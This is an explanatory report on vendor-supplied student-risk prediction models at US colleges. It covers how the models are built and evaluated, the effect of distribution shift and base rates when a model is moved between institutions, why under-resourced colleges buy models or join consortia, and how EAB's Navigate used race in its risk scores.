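# Vendor-supplied predictive models in higher education: why under-resourced colleges rely on them and what can go wrong

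## What a student-risk model is and how a change of students affects it

A student-risk model is a statistical model that uses a student's records to estimate the chance that the student will leave, fail a course or not graduate. Colleges in the United States use these models mainly to decide which students an adviser should contact first. Some colleges build their own. Many buy one from a vendor, a company that usually sells the model as part of advising software, and others get one from a nonprofit or a consortium of colleges. Vasquez, Gándara and colleagues (2026), in *Selling Student Success*, cite an estimate that by 2019 about a third of American four-year institutions and 19% of public two-year colleges had contracted with for-profit companies for predictive analytics, in a market of more than 30 firms.

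Colleges with little money often have the most students at risk and the fewest staff who could build a model. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (Gardner, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that these colleges have increasingly adopted models developed elsewhere. Developers sometimes build these models using data from other colleges' students, so the models may not suit the students they now score. How well a model works depends on how the two groups differ, because some differences barely affect its predictions while others make them useless.

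Vendors also sell predictions about people who have not enrolled yet. EAB (2025), a large seller of college software, shows clients how to model the effect of a scholarship offer on enrolment, and Element451's *Predict 101 for Enrollment Management* describes an admissions officer shifting effort towards an applicant with a low score. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* notes that colleges may also use such tools to project whether an applicant would succeed if admitted. The models discussed here predict only success in courses and retention, which means re-enrolment at the same institution the following fall.

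### From past records to an adviser's call

Building a student-risk model starts with data on former students, because the model needs cases whose outcomes the college already knows. Civitas Learning's *Prediction Model Overview* describes one vendor's whole process. Civitas connects to the college's student information system (the database of enrolments, grades and financial aid) and usually to its learning management system, the website where students find course materials and hand in work. Some colleges add other data, such as swipes of student ID cards. Civitas fits its main model to two years of past enrolment records.

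The vendor uses these records to compute predictors, which are the model's inputs. Some are taken directly from the records, such as high-school grades or credits attempted. Civitas considers more than 100 predictors, most of them calculated from other data, such as how fast a student's grade point average (GPA) has changed or how active the student is online compared with others in the same class. EAB's *Using Navigate Analytics to Inform Data-Driven Planning* (2022) illustrates why vendors calculate these extra predictors with two invented students, Alex and Jamie. Both major in biology and have a first-year GPA of 2.5 and 30 credits, but one eventually graduates and the other drops out. To distinguish them, a model must use something in their records other than grades and credits.

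Someone then has to choose the outcome the model predicts, and that choice determines which students count as losses. EAB's *Understanding the Risk Score* (2018) lists several options, including graduating within four years, graduating within six, and returning the next term or the next fall. Civitas offers "persistence", which means the student enrols in a future term and stays past the deadline for dropping classes, and "completion", which means the student earns a credential from the same college within a set number of years.

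Next comes the fitting. A common form of model is logistic regression, which works with odds. If *p* is a student's chance of leaving, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), so a chance of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The model is

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

where the *x*'s are the student's predictors, the *b*'s are weights and *a* is a constant. Fitting means searching for the constant and the weights that agree best with what happened to the past students. EAB used several regressions of this family, one for each of several groups of students, in the model it describes in EAB's *Student Success Predictive Model Report* (2020). Civitas mostly uses a random forest instead: 1,000 decision trees, each of which sorts students through a series of splits, using a random part of the students and a random choice of predictors, with the results combined at the end. Either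 way, the numbers inside the finished model are a summary of one particular set of past students.

The finished model gives every current student a score. Vendors often present this as the student's chance of staying rather than the risk of leaving. EAB tells its client to expect seven in ten students with a score of 0.7 to persist. Civitas scores students on the first day of term and then at least weekly.

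A risk score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the score at which a student is flagged as at risk. Civitas sorts students into five bands, from very high to very low, and lets a college move the boundaries. EAB suggests that advisers then contact high-risk students one-to-one and low-risk students by email or text. At Lee College, a Texas community college with over 8,000 students, advisers get a list of names every two weeks, according to DataKind, the nonprofit that supplies the model. Setting the threshold is a decision about staff time as well as risk. DataKind's *Empowering Advisors, Supporting Students* puts adviser caseloads at 350 students or more, and a threshold that flags 40% of students would give an adviser with 350 students a list of 140 names.

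### AUC and calibration

Putting students in the right order and giving each of them an accurate number are separate goals for a risk score.

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks students. It is the chance that the model ranks a random student who has the outcome above a random student who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Civitas tells its clients that AUC measures how close a model comes to 100% accuracy, which is misleading because a model can have high accuracy and a low AUC. At one university that Gardner and colleagues studied, 98% of first-year students came back. A model that predicted that every student there would return would be right 98% of the time, but it would identify none of the students who left and would have an AUC of 0.5. Gardner and colleagues chose AUC for this reason. They also compute an AUC gap, the largest difference in AUC between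 any two groups of students, to see whether a model ranks students much less well within some groups than within others.

A model is calibrated if its predicted chances match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of students scored at 30% leave. A model can rank students well without being calibrated, and it can be calibrated without ranking them well. For example, halving every score in a calibrated model leaves the order and the AUC unchanged, but the predicted chances are then half what they should be. Assigning every student the base rate (the share of students who have the outcome) gives predictions that are right on average but doesn't rank students at all.

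Civitas releases a model only if its AUC is between 0.70 and 0.97 and its predicted and actual outcomes agree within 5% for the population tested. The second requirement is fairly weak because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A model can meet it even if its scores are too high for part-time students and too low for full-time ones.

### Who fitted the model, and to whose students

A college that gets its model from outside may be getting any of three quite different things.

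In one arrangement, the vendor fits a model to the college's own past students. Civitas trains each client's model on that client's records, tests it on former students whose records it left out of the training, and retrains it when the data change. The Markup, a news organisation, reported that EAB also fits a separate model for each client. DataKind does the same for its advising tool, Edvise, which it gives to colleges for free; it built Lee College's model from Lee College's data. These are all locally trained models, meaning models fitted to past students of the college that uses them, whoever does the fitting.

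The documentation of Civitas and EAB, both widely used, describes training models on each college's own students. The research literature can give a different impression. *Towards Fair and Privacy-Aware Transfer Learning for Educational Predictive Modeling* (Yao, Cortez and Yu, 2025) states that many community colleges cannot build models of their own, or just use ones that a vendor has fitted somewhere else. Some colleges surely do, so a college that bought its model has to ask the vendor whose students the model was trained on.

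Training a model on a college's own records doesn't guarantee that it will predict well, either. *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction* (Fields, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Concordia University Wisconsin. Three researchers, two of them from other universities, wrote models that Concordia ran on its own records, so the outsiders never saw the data. The 2021 cohort had 720 students, of whom 192 left. A fifth of the students were held back for testing, including about 38 leavers. The three models identified only 37% to 42% of those leavers, though 70% to 85% of the students they marked as leavers did leave. With so few leavers in the test group, a single student moves the first figure by more than two points, so the differences between the models mean little. Still, all three missed most of the leavers,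 which is a concern for a small college. Civitas similarly warns that one year of data may be too little to train on at a college with fewer than 5,000 enrolments a term.

When colleges have too little data of their own, a vendor or consortium can fit a model to the combined records of many colleges. The Predictive Analytics Reporting (PAR) Framework did this on a large scale. Six institutions started it in May 2011 under WCET, a cooperative for educational technology. In Campus Technology's *WCET Federated Database Includes More Than 3 Million Records* (2011), the principal investigator, Phil Ice, argued that unified records could reveal patterns useful to institutions "regardless of their internal level of analytics expertise". Members submitted de-identified records under shared definitions of more than 70 variables. Ellen Wagner and Beth Davis, who helped lead the project, reported in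 EDUCAUSE Review (2013) that the pool held close to 2 million student records and more than 13 million course records. These came from public, private and for-profit institutions, including two-year, four-year, online and campus-based ones. Campus Technology's *A Collaborative for Student Success and Institutional Comparisons* (2014) reported that PAR had more than 20 members by then and sold its analysis as a nonprofit service.

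A model fitted to such a pool describes the pool's average student, and a member with 2,000 students contributes only 0.1% of 2 million records. PAR's analysts seem to have recognised this problem, since they looked for predictors both in the combined sample and at each institution, and gave members customised models. So knowing that a college belongs to a pool is not enough to tell whose students' records determined the weights in its model.

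The remaining option is for a college to use a model already trained elsewhere. Marist College, a liberal arts college in New York State, ran the Open Academic Analytics Initiative, which used data from Marist's students to train a model that predicted who was in academic trouble in a course. *Scaling Learning Analytics across Institutions of Higher Education* reports that in spring 2012 the project deployed its system at two community colleges, Cerritos College and College of the Redwoods, and at Savannah State University, a historically Black university. Spaces4Learning's *Marist College Identifies At-Risk Students With Predictive Analytics, Increases Degree Completion Rates* (2014) calls the model portable and puts the number of students at over 2,200. The model was externally trained, meaning that its parameters came from students of an institution other than the one using it. Marist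 is the source institution, whose data trained the model, and Savannah State is a target institution, where the model is used. The software was open source, so the target institutions did not have to buy it, while Civitas's clients pay for a locally trained model.

### How students can differ from the ones behind the model

Distribution shift is any difference between the students a model was trained on and those it is applied to, whether in their traits, their outcomes or the link between the two. Vendors know about the problem, and a checklist from EAB (2025) says a good model should be built on data from the relevant population. Moving a model to another college introduces shift immediately, but shift can also develop over the years at the college where the model was trained. Civitas retrained models after COVID-19 changed grading, course formats and enrolment all at once.

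The most visible difference is in the students. A research university may have almost no first-year students over 25, while a community college may have hundreds. A model built on the university's data will still produce a score for a 40-year-old parent, but the score will rest on very few past cases, perhaps none. Statisticians call a change in the mix of students covariate shift if students with the same predictor values remain as likely to leave as before. In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated such changes and found that on their own they did not significantly affect the models' performance. But the simulation changed the predictors' averages gradually, and moving a model from a selective university to a commuter college could take it well outside the range of its past cases.

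Base rates also differ widely between institutions. At the four public universities in the study by Gardner and colleagues, first-year retention was 57%, 80%, 94% and 98%, so between 2% and 43% of new students left. Completion rates also differ widely between sectors. Yao, Cortez and Yu cite national figures showing that 39.2% of students at public two-year colleges graduate within three years, while 65.7% at public four-year colleges graduate within six.

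A change in what a predictor means is harder to spot. At a university where nearly everybody studies full-time, a first-year student taking only two courses is unusual, and may well be ill or have dropped classes they were failing. At a community college, people with jobs and children normally study part-time. If part-time status multiplies the odds of leaving by four at the university but by only 1.2 at the college, a model from the university will place the college's part-time students far up the risk list, ahead of full-time students who are at greater risk. Applying the same adjustment to every score can't fix this, because the students are ranked in the wrong order.

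EAB's guide for clients describes a milder example. Its models put more weight on pre-enrolment records in general at an institution with many transfer students, and may rely more on high-school GPA at one with few. Sometimes the only difference is in how the data are calculated or defined. Civitas warns that two learning management systems may calculate grades and engagement differently, so a model trained on one could do poorly on data from the other. Wagner and Davis said that creating common definitions was PAR's biggest challenge.

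Concept shift is a change in the relationship between predictors and outcome, and there is evidence that it does more harm than a change in the mix of students. After their simulation, Yao, Tang and colleagues used 12 years of records from 23 community colleges to examine how retention predictions change when the model is trained on increasingly old cohorts. Concept shift was a key contributor to the loss of performance. The study compared years rather than colleges, so it is indirect evidence about moving a model from one campus to another, but a predictor whose meaning changes should cause the same problem in either case.

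### A worked example: from 10% to 40%

The effect of the base rate is easiest to see when the other differences are held constant. Suppose that 10% of first-year students leave the source institution, a university, and 40% leave the target, a community college. At both, the model flags 70% of the students who will leave and wrongly flags 20% of those who will stay. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two departure rates is narrower than the gap between the highest and lowest rates at the four universities above.

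| Per 1,000 students | Source (10% leave) | Target (40% leave) |
|---|---|---|
| Students who leave | 100 | 400 |
| Leavers flagged | 70 | 280 |
| Leavers missed | 30 | 120 |
| Stayers wrongly flagged | 180 | 120 |
| All students flagged | 250 | 400 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 28% | 70% |

The share of flags that are correct rises from 28% at the university to 70% at the community college because more of the college's students leave, not because the model has improved. Anyone who judged the model by its false alarms would mistake this for an improvement, even though the number of leavers it fails to flag rises from 30 to 120.

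The workload has also grown, from 250 flagged students per 1,000 to 400. If the community college's advisers can see only 250 of those 400, and choose them at random, they will reach about 175 of the 400 students who leave. Choosing the students with the highest scores should reach somewhat more.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a student with a given record will leave equal the institution's overall odds of leaving multiplied by how many times as common that record is among leavers as among stayers. In the example, leavers at the two institutions look alike, and so do stayers, so only the overall odds differ. They are 10 to 90, or 1/9, at the source and 40 to 60, or 2/3, at the target. A student with any given record should therefore have six times the odds of leaving at the target as at the source.

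A score of 20% means the odds of leaving are 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by six gives 6 to 4, or a 60% chance. An adviser who sees "20%" and moves on to the next student has passed over someone who is more likely than not to leave by the next fall.

The table supports the same conclusion. At the source, the university, 28% of flagged students and 4% of unflagged students (30 out of 750) leave. At the target, the community college, 70% of flagged students and 20% of unflagged students (120 out of 600) leave. An unflagged student at the community college is therefore twice as likely to leave as the average student at the university. If the model scored every flagged student at 28% and everyone else at 4%, it would predict 136 leavers among 1,000 students at the target, where 400 actually leave.

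Multiplying every student's odds of leaving by six raises everyone's risk but leaves their ranking unchanged. The AUC is therefore identical at the two institutions, so a college could test a borrowed model, find exactly the AUC the supplier promised, and still have scores that are wrong by 40 percentage points. In the previous section's terms, this is a concept shift, because students with the same record now have a different chance of leaving, but it is an unusually benign one.

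This error is also easy to correct. In a logistic regression, the only change needed is to add the logarithm of 6, about 1.79, to the constant *a*. A college that cannot alter the model can change the threshold instead. To flag everybody with a true risk of at least 20%, the community college would have to set the threshold at a score of 4%. Yao, Cortez and Yu note more generally that a default threshold may work poorly when the populations differ, and they test thresholds reset using the target college's own past outcomes.

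The factor of six is right only if leavers at one college resemble leavers at the other, and the same holds for stayers. Suppose instead that the community college loses more students only because it enrols more people with weak records, and that the model already predicts the risk of such people correctly. The scores would then already be higher, and multiplying the odds by six would greatly overstate the risk. Moving a real model between colleges will involve a mix of the two situations, and a college cannot work out from the base rates alone which one it is closer to. It needs to compare the scores with what happened to its own students.

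### Students who transfer

All of this assumes that "leaving" means the same thing at both institutions, which is doubtful when one is a community college. Both Gardner and colleagues and Yao, Cortez and Yu use the standard definition of retention, which counts students as retained if they are back at the same institution the following fall. Many community college students enrol in order to move on to a university, and this data does not distinguish those who do so after a year from those who drop out.

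Because students who transfer count as leavers, some of the leavers in a locally trained model's data are among the college's strongest students. Good grades in transferable courses may then raise a student's risk score, and the adviser's list will include students who are leaving because they are doing well. Universities lose students to transfer too, but if most of their leavers were struggling, a model trained at a university will give low risk scores to the community college's successful students. When these students transfer, they count as leavers whom the model missed, so part of the fall in its AUC is an artefact of how leaving is defined.

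The base rate also changes. If 100 of the 400 leavers in the example had gone on to a university, the share of all students who dropped out would be 30%, and the odds would need to rise by a factor of about 3.9 instead of 6.

One reason to use an outcome that counts transfers as dropouts is that a college can compute it from its own database. Another may be money, since students who transfer also stop paying the college tuition. Civitas describes persistence to colleges as how likely they are to retain the student. Vasquez and colleagues read 132 public documents from 15 vendors and found that the vendors largely present the problem their products address as one of institutional finances. A college that cares more about whether the student finishes somewhere would want a different outcome. The Virginia study described in Education Next's *Big Data on Campus*, for example, predicts whether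 a student earns a college credential within six years. An outcome like that can credit a student who transfers and then graduates, but it requires records that follow students between institutions, which a college's own database does not hold.

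## Why colleges with few analysts buy models or join consortia

Whether a college can build its own student-risk model depends mostly on its institutional research office, the office that handles data reporting and analysis. These offices tend to be tiny. The average office in the Association for Institutional Research's *2024 AIR National Survey* has 3.8 full-time-equivalent staff. Public four-year institutions average 5.5, while public two-year colleges and private nonprofit four-year institutions both average 2.9. The association approached 1,676 institutions and drew its figures from 552 of them. Staffing rises steeply with enrolment:

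| Students (full-time equivalent) | All institutions | Public two-year | Public four-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3,000 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 3,000 to 4,999 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 5,000 to 9,999 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 to 19,999 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| 20,000 or more | 10.1 | 4.5 | 10.5 |

At institutions with fewer than 3,000 students, 41% of research offices have one full-time position or less. Below 10,000 students, public two-year and four-year institutions have offices fairly similar in size, so much of the gap between 2.9 and 5.5 staff exists because community colleges are smaller. But a community college with 20,000 students has fewer than half the research staff of a university that size. Few community colleges are that big, though, and the 4.5 figure for them may be based on only a few replies.

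Small colleges have more research staff relative to enrolment. Public two-year colleges average one research employee for about 1,400 students, while public four-year institutions average one for about 2,200. But much of the work doesn't shrink with the student body. A college with 2,000 students has to complete federal surveys just as a university with 40,000 does, and building a risk model takes roughly the same effort at either. An office of ten can spare someone for a few months, but an office of two probably can't.

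The offices are not growing either. At the 147 institutions that answered the survey in 2018, 2021 and 2024, average staffing fell from 4.0 to 3.8 and then 3.7. Leaders of offices at public two-year colleges put their ideal staffing at 4.6, against the 2.9 they have, though most department heads would like more people. In an earlier poll by the Association for Institutional Research (2023), 44% of respondents said their office had too little analytical support to get through its workload. In offices with one position or less, 73% often felt overwhelmed, compared with about 60% in larger ones. One respondent, who was running a one-person office with no prospect of expansion, wrote, "I accomplish what is necessary and a little more." Only 24% of the 300 members contacted replied, so the poll's percentages are rough.

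### What building a model takes

Before a college can fit a predictive model, it needs linked records, with one row per past student that combines admissions data, grades, financial aid and perhaps online activity. Different departments usually keep these data in separate systems, so someone has to match the records and settle the definitions. Small colleges have the records but little help linking them. In the Association for Institutional Research's 2024 survey, 10% of research offices at public two-year colleges had technical support staff, compared with 26% at public four-year institutions. Analysts elsewhere in the administration could do some of the work, but only 25% of public two-year colleges have any, compared with 52% of public four-year institutions.

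The college also needs records from enough past students. Civitas warns colleges with fewer than 5,000 enrolments a term, which include many small institutions, about training on a single year of data. A small college can combine several years of records, but older cohorts may behave differently from current students.

Lack of skill seems to be less of an obstacle than one might expect. About 70% of research staff at public two-year colleges hold a graduate degree, about the same share as at public four-year institutions. Logistic regression is standard in graduate statistics courses, so many of these staff could fit a basic risk model. A degree is weaker evidence that they could tune a random forest or test whether a model's error rates differ between groups of students.

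Upkeep is probably the hardest part for a very small office. The model needs new data every term and retraining when grading policies or courses change, and advisers need somebody to ask when a score looks wrong. If the only analyst leaves, the college may have nobody who understands the model.

A small college is most likely to lack analyst time and continuity. Sometimes it also has too few past students to train a model on, and buying a model doesn't necessarily solve that. A vendor that fits a model to the college's own records supplies the labour and upkeep, but has the same few hundred leavers to learn from. Only a model trained partly or wholly on other institutions' students avoids this shortage, but it risks distribution shift.

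### The pressure to act

Few colleges would go to this trouble or expense without pressure to keep more students. *Under a Watchful Eye*, an APM Reports investigation (Barshay and Aslanian, 2019), describes how that pressure built up as states cut funding for public universities after the 2008 recession, tuition rose, and the Obama administration criticised colleges for poor graduation rates. Fewer than 40% of students who started at two-year colleges were getting an associate degree within six years.

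The Bill and Melinda Gates, Kresge and Lumina foundations then gave colleges grants to buy data tools and software. Mark Milliron, who had awarded such grants at the Gates Foundation, left to start Civitas. He told the reporters that colleges "can't afford to hire their own data scientists", or the hardware to run the data systems. When investors suggested that he sell to Stanford and Duke, he replied that such universities would not be interested and that his company was targeting the bottom half of the market.

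Some states also tie part of a college's funding to results such as the number of credentials it awards. ZogoTech, a vendor whose website Vasquez and colleagues examined, quotes an official at North Central Texas College who estimated that ZogoTech's product had helped find 706 credentials in 2023, worth more than $1 million in performance funding. The estimate comes from a testimonial on a sales page, but it shows why a college might see such software as an investment.

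Falling enrolment gives colleges another reason to buy models or join consortia. In 2019 Barshay and Aslanian reported a forecast that the college-age population would shrink by 15% after 2025. A college that cannot easily replace its dropouts with new students has more to gain from keeping its current students.

### What colleges pay, and how many buy

James Wiley, an analyst at the research firm Eduventures, told Barshay and Aslanian that colleges typically paid $300,000 a year for these products. He estimated the whole market at $500 million. Eduventures consults for companies in this industry, so Wiley wasn't a disinterested source, but the article's estimate of 1,400 colleges using predictive analytics, multiplied by $300,000, comes to $420 million, which is close to his market figure. Georgia State University paid EAB a heavily discounted $150,000 because it had signed up early.

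The typical price of $300,000 a year seems to weaken the argument that small colleges buy models because they cannot afford analysts. If an analyst costs $100,000 a year including benefits (an assumed figure), the same money would pay for three, which would double the research office at an average public two-year college. The argument is stronger if small colleges pay far less than the typical price, or if they are buying more than a model. Vendors often include advising software, and a product may be available sooner than a new team. A college also can't always use a software grant to pay for a permanent post.

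A planned purchase in Mississippi shows how much less a vendor's product can cost than an analyst. Mississippi Information Technology Services' *Notice of Intent to Certify Sole Source* (2026) describes a plan to pay AspirEDU up to $997,500 until June 2029 for Dropout Detective, on behalf of the state's community college board. Over three years, that is about $332,500 a year. If all fifteen of the state's community colleges used it, the cost would be about $22,000 a year each, or roughly a fifth of the assumed cost of an analyst. The agency's *Sole Source Notification of Award* (2026) reports that nobody objected to the purchase, which still required board approval and a negotiated contract.

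Dropout Detective is a narrower product than the ones Civitas and EAB sell. According to the Mississippi Community College Board's *MS Community College Services and Contracts*, it gives each student a "risk index" for dropping out of or failing courses that are online or make heavy use of Canvas, a learning management system. The state's notice says that the product needs no support from a college's IT staff except the Canvas administrator, and that a college can be using it within a week of signing. Those features would appeal to a college with two analysts, but the notice was written to justify buying without competitive bids, which requires the state to argue that no other product will do. A week leaves little time to fit and test a model on a college's own past students, so at least part of the method probably arrives ready-made, and a college using it would want to know where the weights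 came from.

The estimates of adoption are seven years old and less solid than those of price. Vasquez and colleagues take their figures by sector (about a third of four-year institutions and 19% of public two-year colleges) from another edition of Barshay and Aslanian's article, and add 15% for private for-profit institutions. According to the APM Reports edition, a third of all institutions had bought the tools. The two editions can't both be quite right, because the lower rate at public two-year colleges would bring the overall average below a third.

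Other surveys give much higher figures because their questions are broader. Vasquez and colleagues mention a 2018 survey across three higher education associations in which 89% of respondents reported using "predictive analytics", which could include enrolment forecasts as well as homemade models. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that only a minority of college leaders use predictive analytics campuswide, and that some have had students wrongly flagged as at risk.

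If the figures by sector are roughly right, public two-year colleges bought models less often than public four-year institutions, despite having greater need. They have smaller research offices and lower completion rates. Price may be one reason. At an average public two-year college, which has 4,157 students, $300,000 comes to $72 a student, compared with $25 at an average public four-year institution. Vendors may charge smaller colleges less, which would narrow the gap. A college short of advisers also gets less out of even a good list of students to call.

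Buying a model also takes some expertise. The guide *Choosing a Predictive Analytics Vendor* observes that many colleges pick a vendor on word of mouth. Talking to other customers is sensible, but a recommendation from a university with 30,000 students is weak evidence of how well a model will rank students at a college with 2,000. The smaller college would need analysts to find out, and it has few of them.

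### How vendors describe the problem

Vendors have noticed the shortage of analysts and use it in their marketing. Vasquez and colleagues studied this marketing. They found 53 vendors through a Google search and kept the 15 for-profit companies that do the modelling themselves and define success by students' educational outcomes, such as persistence or graduation. Between October and December 2024, they collected 132 documents from those companies' websites, including product pages, case studies, blog posts and podcast transcripts. They coded passages by theme, looking at what problem the vendor named, whom it blamed and how it portrayed students.

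The main problem described in this material is that colleges get too little insight from their data. ZogoTech calls them "data rich yet information poor". Vendors attribute this to records scattered across systems that don't share data, a lack of money and technically skilled staff, and analyses that leave out students' behaviour. The first two explanations match what the staffing surveys suggest. The third is more convenient for the vendors, because a model that includes logins, library visits or meal plans is harder for a small college to build. Vasquez and colleagues also note that the documents rarely explain what an adviser should do after learning that a student seldom visits the library.

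The second finding was that vendors emphasize institutional finances. Of the 15 vendors' websites, 12 used the words "revenue" or "ROI" (return on investment). Civitas, for example, credits its approach with $1.2 million in net tuition revenue at the University of Central Oklahoma. An administrator who has to justify a six-figure subscription may find that more persuasive than a measure of predictive performance such as AUC.

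Vasquez and colleagues also found that vendors rarely mention students' strengths, though they acknowledge that colleges create obstacles, such as scheduling courses when working students can't attend. The causes vendors list for dropping out tend to be things students lack, such as study habits, confidence or maturity. The researchers found one clear exception, an article in which the vendor Ocelot argued for treating students' identities as assets. They worry that a college whose staff read a lot of vendors' material will keep trying to change its students and neglect problems with its own timetable or paperwork.

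The documents are not enough to establish this last concern. The study covers only public marketing, not the models, the contracts or what colleges did after buying. It is good evidence of what vendors think will appeal to colleges, but finding out whether staff shortages actually lead colleges to sign would require asking the colleges. The lower adoption at two-year institutions suggests that shortages can't be the whole explanation.

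### Joining with other colleges

A college that cannot build a model alone can share the work with others. The PAR Framework offered its members analysts as well as pooled student records. Each college first had to convert its own records to PAR's shared definitions, which is much of the work of building a model, but PAR then did the modelling and provided comparisons with other institutions.

Hobsons, a commercial vendor, bought PAR in 2016. In 2019, Barshay and Aslanian named Hobsons as one of the biggest companies in the market, alongside EAB and Civitas. Vasquez and colleagues left Hobsons off their 2024 list of vendors because another company had absorbed it. A college that joined a nonprofit consortium to avoid depending on a vendor could therefore have ended up depending on one, and then seen that vendor bought by another company.

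Other consortia were never aimed at small colleges. Colorado State, Florida, Indiana and Michigan founded Unizin in 2014 to share educational technology and data. Each has well over 20,000 students, and research offices at public four-year institutions of that size average more than ten people. Universities like these can contribute engineers and money to a joint project, while a community college with one analyst has less to offer and less time for committee work.

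Mississippi's colleges cooperate in a more modest way, through a state board that negotiates one purchase for many of them. Mississippi Information Technology Services says that AspirEDU added features for the system, including one that lets staff follow students enrolled at one college who take a course at another. A single college would have had trouble getting that feature built. But the state has spent $1.74 million on the company's products since 2014, and buying together does not by itself give any college an analyst who can check the scores.

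### Whether colleges have an alternative

Austin Community College in Texas looks like a counterexample to the claim that small colleges have no choice but to buy their systems. In 2026 it began developing a "digital twin", a continually updated picture of each student drawn from the college's various systems. *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success* (Bay, 2026) reports a grant of $875,000 for the project and about 46,000 students.

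Austin Community College is building the platform with outside help. Its *ACC Board of Trustees February 2 Recap* (2026) records a unanimous vote to authorise a contract with Resource Integrators to begin development. The work starts with linking the student information system, the learning management system and the advising platforms. *From AI Chaos to Human-in-the-Loop Operations* (2026), a conference session by Marshall, the college's chief information officer, and Prabhu, the chief executive of another firm, imaginX, credits the design of the college's approach to the college and imaginX. It isn't clear how the two firms divide the work. The Digital Twin Consortium's *Testbed* lists the college as lead developer of a related project, which aims to test whether a digital twin can identify at-risk students using grades, class participation and an automated analysis of their emotions.

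The funding is not evidence of a cheap alternative either. The Trellis Foundation's grant of $875,000 over three years comes to about $292,000 a year, almost exactly the typical price of a vendor's product in 2019. The platform gets only part of that, because the grant also supports a new programme for electricians and AI training for small businesses, according to Austin Community College's *ACC Launches AI Initiative to Predict Student Needs and Strengthen Workforce Training* (2026).

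The result may not include a student-risk model. Austin Community College's *ACC Prepares for September 8 Soft Launch of Digital Twin Initiative* (2026) describes the first phase as a dashboard and a chatbot that help students find dates, services and answers to common questions. The chancellor, Russell Lowery-Hart, told Bay that the college wants a student who gets a bad grade to be notified and offered tutoring straight away. A simple rule could do that without estimating anybody's chance of leaving. This might be a better use of the money if offering help soon after spotting a problem matters more than the quality of the prediction. But it wouldn't show whether a community college can build a risk model for less than a vendor charges.

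Florida International University combines buying with building. Its staff produce their own models using DataRobot software that automates much of the modelling. In EdTech Magazine's *AI Tools to Reduce College Dropout Rates* (2026), Hiselgis Perez, who runs the university's analysis office, says the software made a long, complex task simple. The models estimate each student's chance of being retained or graduating, and the university treats anyone below 70% as at risk. Vasquez and colleagues excluded self-service modelling platforms from their study because the institution, not the vendor, controls the model's design. That control would be useful to a small college too, and Perez thinks most institutions have the data to do something similar. But they also need staff. Florida International is a large university with an associate vice president for analysis, while the average institution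 with under 3,000 students has about two people to do everything.

Newer AI tools may matter more for those two people. AI coding agents can write and run the program that fits a logistic regression or a random forest, and they can help with the tedious work of matching records. Pretrained models for tabular data, such as TabPFN, can make predictions from a small table without a separate round of training, which might help colleges with few past students. Both reduce the specialist labour needed for a first model. An analyst who would have needed months in 2019 could plausibly have a model to test within days.

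It is unclear how many small colleges are using AI agents to build their own risk models. Campus Technology's *Supporting Citizen Developers and AI Innovation at UC San Diego* (2026) describes a programme that lets people across the campus build their own AI tools, with open-weight models running on the university's own computers. UC San Diego is a large research university, and general AI tools are not risk models, so the example shows only that people outside a central IT department can now make software that once required one. A small college trying the same with student records would still need permission to use the data and a secure place to keep it. It would also need an analyst who knows, for instance, that a code in the 2022 records means something different from the same code in 2024, because an agent can't reliably work out undocumented changes from the tables.

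## EAB Navigate at public universities

More is publicly known about EAB's Navigate than about any other commercial student-risk model, because the reporter Todd Feathers used public records laws to obtain documents that EAB normally gives only to its clients. He published his investigation in The Markup in March 2021. More than 500 universities were then using Navigate's risk scores. Several used race to calculate them, and the software labelled Black students high risk far more often than White students. EAB (2026) now reports reaching over 850 schools and 10 million students, though not all of those schools necessarily use the scores.

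### What an adviser sees

Navigate sorts students into high, moderate and low risk, which the software coloured red, yellow and green. An adviser can open a student's profile to see some of the factors behind the score. EAB lists eight of these "influencers", including cumulative GPA, the trend in GPA and the average outcome in the student's major. EAB's staff pick the ones an adviser is most likely to be able to act on. Race is not among the eight, so an adviser can't tell from this page whether it affected the score.

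What "red" means depends on a setting. EAB's *Risk Threshold Configuration Report* (2020), written for one client, offers three ready-made options:

| Setting | Red if chance of persisting is below | Current students in red | Past students in red who persisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 33% | 4% | 35% |
| Population Health | 39% | 5% | 36% |
| Terciles | 88% | 33% | 74% |

Under the third setting, a student with an 87% chance of persisting gets the same colour as one with a 20% chance. An adviser who doesn't know which setting the college chose could easily mistake the first student for a likely dropout.

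The Major Explorer tool shows how a student's risk might fall in a different major. EAB's *Student Success Predictive Model Review and Analysis* (2015), a training presentation for the University of Texas at San Antonio, recommends using risk predictions to explore other majors. It also warns advisers not to make all their "red" students switch to a "green" major, and reminds them that red is "a probability, not a fate". EAB was evidently aware of this danger by 2015, but at the universities The Markup examined, faculty and advisers rarely received any training in interpreting the scores.

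### What goes into the score

According to Feathers, EAB trains each client's model on two to ten or more years of that client's own outcomes. In August 2020, EAB built a model for the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee that predicts whether a student will return the next term, and trained it on students who entered between 2006 and 2018. A month later, it built one for South Dakota State University that predicts whether a student will return the next fall, and trained it on students who entered between 2010 and 2018. Each model has five sub-models: one for students who have not yet enrolled, one for the first day of classes, and three for students with increasing numbers of credits.

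The predictors include high-school grades and rank, test scores, credits attempted, college GPA, age, gender and race. Neither model includes family income or financial aid, so race may partly be a proxy for students' finances.

EAB calls a predictor "high impact" if it accounts for more than 5% of the variance in scores among the students in a sub-model. At Milwaukee, race is high impact in the sub-models for before enrolment and the first day, and a minor predictor in the other three. At South Dakota State, race appears in all five sub-models but is never high impact. Race probably matters less in Milwaukee's later sub-models because college grades, once available, are better predictors. Race therefore affects scores most for new students, whom advisers know least and who may still be choosing a major.

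The "high-impact" label doesn't give the direction or size of the effect, so it doesn't show whether race lowered a Black student's score, or by how much. EAB also cautions that the high-impact list can change from one version of a model to the next because many of the predictors overlap.

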